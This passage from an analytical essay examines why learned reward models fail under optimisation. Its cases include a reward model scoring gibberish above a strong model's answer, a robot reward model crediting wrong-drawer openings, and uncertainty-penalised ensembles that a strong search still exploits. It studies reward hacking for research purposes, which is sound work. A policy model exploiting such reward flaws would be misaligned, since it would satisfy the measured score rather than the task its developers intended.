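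The measure of damage adds up how far the learned reward outgrew true accuracy during this second stage. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Distance from the training data and disagreement between reward models can give conflicting signs of unreliability. The most conservative version's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed about them slightly more, with an average spread of 2.09 against 1.80.

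The headline result is much less convincing. Three values in random order would come out in rising order one time in six, and the second stage also penalised movement more heavily for the more conservative versions. The low damage in the least conservative run could also be an artefact of scaling. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its starting value plus a tiny constant, and the gap between learned and true reward in that run reached about −3 million. The formula gives roughly that figure if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later one contained 36%. The damage measure ignores negative gaps, so in that run it may have counted only batches with no correct answers.

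### When the search finds confident mistakes

An optimiser can still maximise a score that is penalised for disagreement between reward models. Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, whereas training against a penalised ensemble searches for responses that the models agree in scoring highly. These include both good answers and bad answers that the models all overrate.

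In the example with scores of 5 and 9, if one response in 1,000 is an exploit and the rest are good answers, best-of-1,000 without a penalty returns an exploit about 63% of the time. If the ensemble's spread is 3 on all but one in 1,000 exploits, and 0.4 on that one, the penalty lowers most exploits' scores to 3, below the good answers' 4. But one response in a million is an exploit that still scores 8.2. With the penalty, best-of-1,000 returns an exploit only 0.1% of the time, and with a million candidates the rate rises back to about 63%.

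So the uncertainty penalty lets developers search 1,000 times harder before they encounter the same problem. It helps less in KL-penalised training, where the optimal policy puts more than half its probability on exploits once β falls below about 0.58 without the uncertainty penalty, or about 0.30 with it. Developers could lose the benefit by roughly halving β.

The important number is the share of exploits that the uncertainty estimate misses. Ordinary sampling may produce too few exploits to estimate this share, and a search for high penalised scores will concentrate on the exploits that the estimate misses. This is consistent with the ensemble experiments, in which combining scores delayed or reduced exploitation but did not always prevent it.

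### Calibration during training

To know whether a reward model's confidence is accurate, researchers have to measure its calibration on the outputs that training produces. Better results after training don't show that the confidence is accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) says that nobody had measured this calibration on a policy's own outputs as they change during reinforcement learning.

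They turned a 27-billion-parameter language model into a judge that estimates the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem has the correct final answer, without access to the reference answer. They calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labelled solutions from other language models and then kept the judge fixed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against it for 100 steps.

Over 25,600 solutions produced during training, the judge's expected calibration error was 7.4 percentage points. The same underlying language model, used in the ordinary way through its next-token probabilities, had an error of 14.1 points. Training against the calibrated judge raised the small model's accuracy on a set of 500 test problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly what training on the answer key achieved. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

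The judge did worse in a separate run on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. It gave solutions an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Recalibration with a few more labels might correct that average, but the method adjusts only two numbers and doesn't change the order of the judge's probabilities, so any exploit ranked above a correct solution would stay above it.

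Measuring calibration is harder for reward models that score unfinished solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes a test that samples eight solutions per question and generates eight continuations from each partial solution. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer serves as the true probability of success. With only eight continuations, the standard error of that share can reach 18 percentage points. The test also uses ordinary samples, so good calibration on it wouldn't show whether the model stays calibrated under a strong search.

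The gibberish experiment gives rough evidence of how well calibrated a reward model is under a strong search. In the second setting, Skywork's reward model scored the gibberish above GPT-5's answer every time. The average gap was 26 points, which amounts to near certainty that the gibberish was better, so the model was about as badly calibrated as it could be.

### Which reward models meet the criterion?

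The combined criterion requires accuracy on ordinary inputs, calibration on a named set of inputs, and useful learning from abstentions. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge comes closest to meeting it. The judge roughly meets the first two conditions on the solutions their small model wrote during the main training run, if an average error of 7.4 points is acceptable. It fails the calibration condition on the harder problems, and it never abstains, so the third condition remains untested.

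This was also a weak search by a small model against a much larger judge, on a task where "correct" has a fairly clear meaning. None of the ensembles or distance penalties has passed a comparable test on outputs from a strong search for high values of its own combined score. The best evidence so far that a reward model can detect where it is unreliable is limited to moderately difficult mathematics problems and 100 steps of training.

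## What a clean distinction would require

Scores, internal measurements, repairs and uncertainty estimates all provide some evidence about why reward models make mistakes, but none of them reliably separates semantic errors from structural ones. It's easier to see why by working backwards from the evidence that would be enough. A clean distinction seems to need:

1. a standard of correctness for the input that doesn't depend on the reward model,
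2. a description of what the model learned that neither lists all its outputs nor excuses every error,
3. normal scoring conditions that someone fixes before seeing the errors, without mentioning right answers,
4. an intervention that affects the two kinds of error differently, such as a repair that adds no information about the goal, and
5. a verdict that stays the same when the search gets stronger or the level of description changes.

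### Right answers and learned rules

The least controversial requirement is an independent standard. If the reward model's own score decided what was right, there would be no errors to classify. Luo and colleagues met this requirement by measuring the drawers in the simulator. Their 20 mm cut-off for a wrong-drawer failure is a bit arbitrary, but training against Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures by 10 to 12 points with cut-offs from 5 to 50 mm.

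A description of what the model learned can go wrong in two ways. If it matches every output, as "good response or member of E" does, every error counts as semantic. Some linguists take a similar position on language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". If we instead assume that the model learned the target concept and treat every failure as a lapse, every error counts as structural.

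*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that performance can be a misleading sign of competence in both directions. A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the subject, and an anxious student can fail despite knowing it. Researchers who study language models mostly worry about the first possibility, but a fair description of a reward model has to allow for both.

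*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that we can still credit a model with a competence after it fails a task if something else explains the failure better than a lack of competence would. For example, language models have struggled with questions about the letters in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. This is a good explanation because anyone can check how the model splits words, and because it predicts trouble with other spelling questions.

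The gibberish is harder to excuse this way. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, Skywork's reward model gave 43.75 to text full of strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", and 30.63 to GPT-5's story. Annotators' comparisons probably contain few such strings, so the reward model may process them badly. That can't fully explain the high score, because the random strings that Zhang and colleagues tested were also full of unusual tokens and scored low.

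### Failed attempts and attempts at something else

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give a more detailed account of capabilities in machine-learning models. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. "Attempt" here means that the task predicts the model's outputs better than other tasks do. It doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

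One proposed test is to change the input and check that the output changes when the difference matters to the task and stays the same when it doesn't. Suppose a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is also the correct sum. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model still outputs 57, so it wasn't doing addition.

Harding and Sharadin write about capabilities, but their account suggests a definition of each kind of error. A structural error would be a failed attempt to score the target concept, and a semantic error would be an attempt to score something else.

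Robometer's error counts as semantic. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the bottom drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer should have scored lower. Their average score instead rose from 0.679 to 0.761, as it had for the top drawer.

The gibberish also counts as a semantic error, which is more surprising. Removing the last eighth of a page of gibberish doesn't change its quality as an answer, so the score should have stayed the same, but it fell sharply. That same drop was the main reason for calling the error structural.

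The two classifications conflict because the test examines one output at a time. "Good answer" explains Skywork's scores very well overall but the gibberish scores very badly. Harding and Sharadin also restrict the test to inputs that could occur in deployment, which would exclude the gibberish unless developers planned a strong search. They accept that no test of behaviour can separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, so in those cases researchers have to look inside the model.

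### Conditions fixed in advance

Someone who can recognise a forged vase keeps that ability in a badly lit room. Bad lighting is a fair excuse for a mistake because we can define good lighting without saying which vases are forged. If we defined "normal conditions" only as those in which a model gives the right score, every error would count as structural.

For a reward model, developers could list the languages, formats and lengths it should handle, the policies whose responses it will score, and the strongest search they plan to run. They would have to write the list before the search, because otherwise they could dismiss any input that exposed a failure as abnormal. Luo and colleagues took this kind of precaution in their stacking task by fixing each prediction, and the comparison that would test it, before training.

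Opening the wrong drawer counts as normal on any reasonable list, because the starting policy did so in 14.1% of attempts, in the same scene and with the same camera and instruction. The gibberish counts as normal if the list covers reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, but not if it covers only ordinary language model responses.

The starting policy does produce members of the set E, but very rarely, so developers would need a cut-off for rarity. They could excuse the error with a cut-off of one in 100,000 but not with one in ten million, and either choice seems arbitrary.

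### Repairs that give away the answer

Neurologists have a similar problem with patients who can't name things. The patient may have lost the knowledge (a storage disorder) or may still have it but be unable to reach it (an access disorder). *Semantic dementia*, a clinical overview, describes a test in which the doctor gives the first letter of the object's name or offers three words to choose from. A patient with Alzheimer's disease may then find the word, but a patient with semantic dementia, who is losing the meanings of words, will not.

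The cue contains information, so a patient who guesses among three words will be right a third of the time. A first-letter cue works as a test because the letter isn't enough to produce "accordion" if the patient no longer knows the word. Similarly, a repair can separate structural from semantic errors only if it would fail on a model that had learned the wrong concept.

Re-rendering doesn't meet this condition. With the other drawers back in place, only the middle one could look newly opened, so even a model that tracks "the robot opened a drawer" would score those frames correctly.

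Re-rendering added information about the goal that Robometer's scores lacked. Luo and colleagues say that it needs no labels, and it's true that nobody told the software which attempts had succeeded. The instruction also already mentioned the middle drawer, but someone had to specify which object in the simulator it referred to, and the scores didn't reflect that connection. Picking out one of three drawers takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

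A better test would keep the instruction but reset the middle drawer instead, leaving the upper drawer where the robot had moved it. A model with the right concept should then give a low score. Robometer would probably give a high one, since it gave the original wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.61.

A repair can also use very little information and still supply the goal. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which has "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" as possible answers. A model that can produce all three may need only one labelled example to learn which kind of answer is wanted. That example teaches it the goal but no arithmetic. So a repair that needs only a few labels doesn't show that a reward model already had the target concept. The edit that removed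 a penalty for hedging comes closer to what we need, because it used no correctness labels.

Tests for a distinction inside the network have a similar limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a system can't tell two inputs apart, and no response is correct for both, it must get at least one wrong. So if a reward model represents a good answer and a bad one identically, no reward head could rank them correctly, and the head isn't the source of the error. But a model may also distinguish two inputs without using the distinction properly.

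### Verdicts that change

A stronger search reveals different errors, but it shouldn't change what kind of error a given mistake is. Someone who thinks that concepts are relative to a range of inputs will object, fairly, that this assumes what it should prove. But the distinction wouldn't be much use if mistakes changed kind whenever someone searched harder. If no stable classification is possible, concepts probably are relative to a range of inputs.

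Whether we reach the same verdict on Robometer in different experiments depends on the question we ask. In a second version of the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the robot's network and let training choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steered its movements. With one of the two training methods, the search settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell, whereas success had risen in the main experiment. If we ask whether optimisation reduces success, Robometer passes in the main experiment but fails in this one. If we instead ask what Robometer rewards, "the robot opened a drawer" explains its behaviour in both.

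The verdict also depends on what we count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the software that splits text into tokens as part of the background conditions, but regard such choices as largely conventional. Robometer combined with the re-rendering software can tell the middle drawer from the upper one, but Robometer alone can't. We can count the software as part of the reward model or not, but we have to specify which system we mean when we make a claim about the error.

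### Applying the requirements

| Requirement | One-in-a-million example | Gibberish | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standard | Met by stipulation | Met, though without human ratings | Met by measuring the drawers |
| Description of what the model learned | Fails: two descriptions fit | Fails: no short description predicts new cases | Mostly met by "opened a drawer" |
| Normal conditions fixed in advance | Partly met: no cut-off for rarity | Fails: no stated range | Met: the error occurs before training |
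| Intervention that separates the kinds | Fails: only scores are specified | Not tested | Fails: re-rendering supplies the answer |
| Stable verdict | Fails: depends on the number of candidates | Fails: depends on whether we judge one score or the whole model | Mostly met once we specify the system |
| Missing evidence | Facts about the model's internals | Human ratings, swapped prompts and a head edit without quality labels | A swapped reset |

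The wrong-drawer error comes closest to meeting all five requirements and can reasonably be called semantic. The stacking results are the main reason for caution, because Robometer's bias toward one side of the table doesn't fit a simple description of what it learned.

The one-in-a-million example fails because it specifies only the scores, not how the model produces them. We could add that the representation separates members of E from good responses and that a single bad weight in the head causes the error, or that annotators had praised similar responses. Either addition would make one classification much more natural than the other.

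Researchers could gather much of the missing evidence on the gibberish fairly easily. People could compare it with GPT-5's answers on all 100 prompts, and they would almost certainly prefer GPT-5's. Scoring each string with a different prompt would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues scored every string with the prompt it was written for, so it isn't clear how much the high scores depend on the prompt. Editing the head would be harder, since the edit would have to lower the gibberish scores without using examples that people had labelled good or bad.

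### Sorting errors by what repairs them

If the requirements are too demanding, developers could classify errors by which repair works. Some errors would need a change to the input, others a change to the reward head, and others new training data. This classification is useful to anyone fixing a reward model, and it doesn't depend on a theory of concepts.

The check that Luo and colleagues recommend before training is practical in the same way. Developers run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the average scores. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with, the check predicts that training will make them more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies, and they made it before training in seven. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Developers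 don't need to know why the reward model makes the error, but they do have to suspect wrong-object failures before they can label them.

If we sort errors by what repairs them, we can no longer claim that each error belongs to one kind. Re-rendering fixed the wrong-drawer problem by changing Robometer's input. On a second drawer layout, multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on labelled outcomes also worked, raising success by 15.5 points with no significant change in wrong-drawer failures. The same error would therefore belong in two categories, and the categories would change whenever someone invented a new repair.

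### A scale instead of two kinds

Neurologists have found that their distinction between lost knowledge and knowledge a patient can't reach is less tidy than it first looked. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes evidence for both in the same disease. Some patients make consistent errors with words and drawings, which suggests they have lost the knowledge. But one patient's problems naming drawings differed from their problems understanding words, which suggests trouble reaching the knowledge.

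According to *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, "access disorder" also covers two different problems. A patient may be unable to get from spoken words to their meanings, or may have poor control over which information comes to mind. Rapp and Caramazza (1993) subtitled *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage* "a question of theory", and the theory is still unsettled. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* counts four main theories of access problems after a stroke, none of which explains all the symptoms.

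Reward models might similarly need a scale, or several, instead of two kinds of error. One scale could measure how much search it takes to find an error. Five attempts by the robot's starting policy have a better than even chance of including a wrong-drawer failure, whereas it takes about 693,000 responses to have the same chance of finding a member of E. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies a related idea to reasoning problems, with one threshold for problems that a model solves reliably and another for those it has practically no chance of solving with limited computation. A scale like this helps developers decide how hard to search, but it measures only how rare an error is, not what caused it.

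Donoway and colleagues offer a scale that comes closer to what the model learned. They want to know whether extra training brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. The loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, measured in bits. Their measure, excess description length, is

(total loss on n training examples, each measured just before the model learns from it) − n × (average loss on new examples after training)

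Suppose a reward model starts by guessing between two answers, with a loss of 1 bit per comparison, and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits after 1,000 comparisons. If the loss drops all at once after the first 20 comparisons, the measure is 20 × 0.8 = 16 bits, and if it drops after 500, the measure is 500 × 0.8 = 400 bits. Both runs start and finish with the same loss, but the first looks more like training brought out something the model already had.

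If the measure were applied to repairs, a low number would suggest a structural error and a high number a semantic one. But the measure depends on the inputs. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule's contribution is roughly the number of bits it saves each time it applies, multiplied by how often it applies. Suppose the reward model gives the correct label a probability of about one in a thousand on comparisons involving E, so that learning the right rule saves 10 bits on each. On the starting policy's responses, where E is rare, correcting E saves 0.00001 bits per comparison on average. If E is involved in 55% of comparisons after optimisation, the same correction saves 5.5 bits.

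The measure also depends on the training method, so an inefficient method could make the same error look more semantic. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. They also say that it measures how well a model predicts labels, not the meaning of what the model represents. A developer could use it to estimate how much training a repair will take, but not to determine whether the reward model had understood the goal before the repair.
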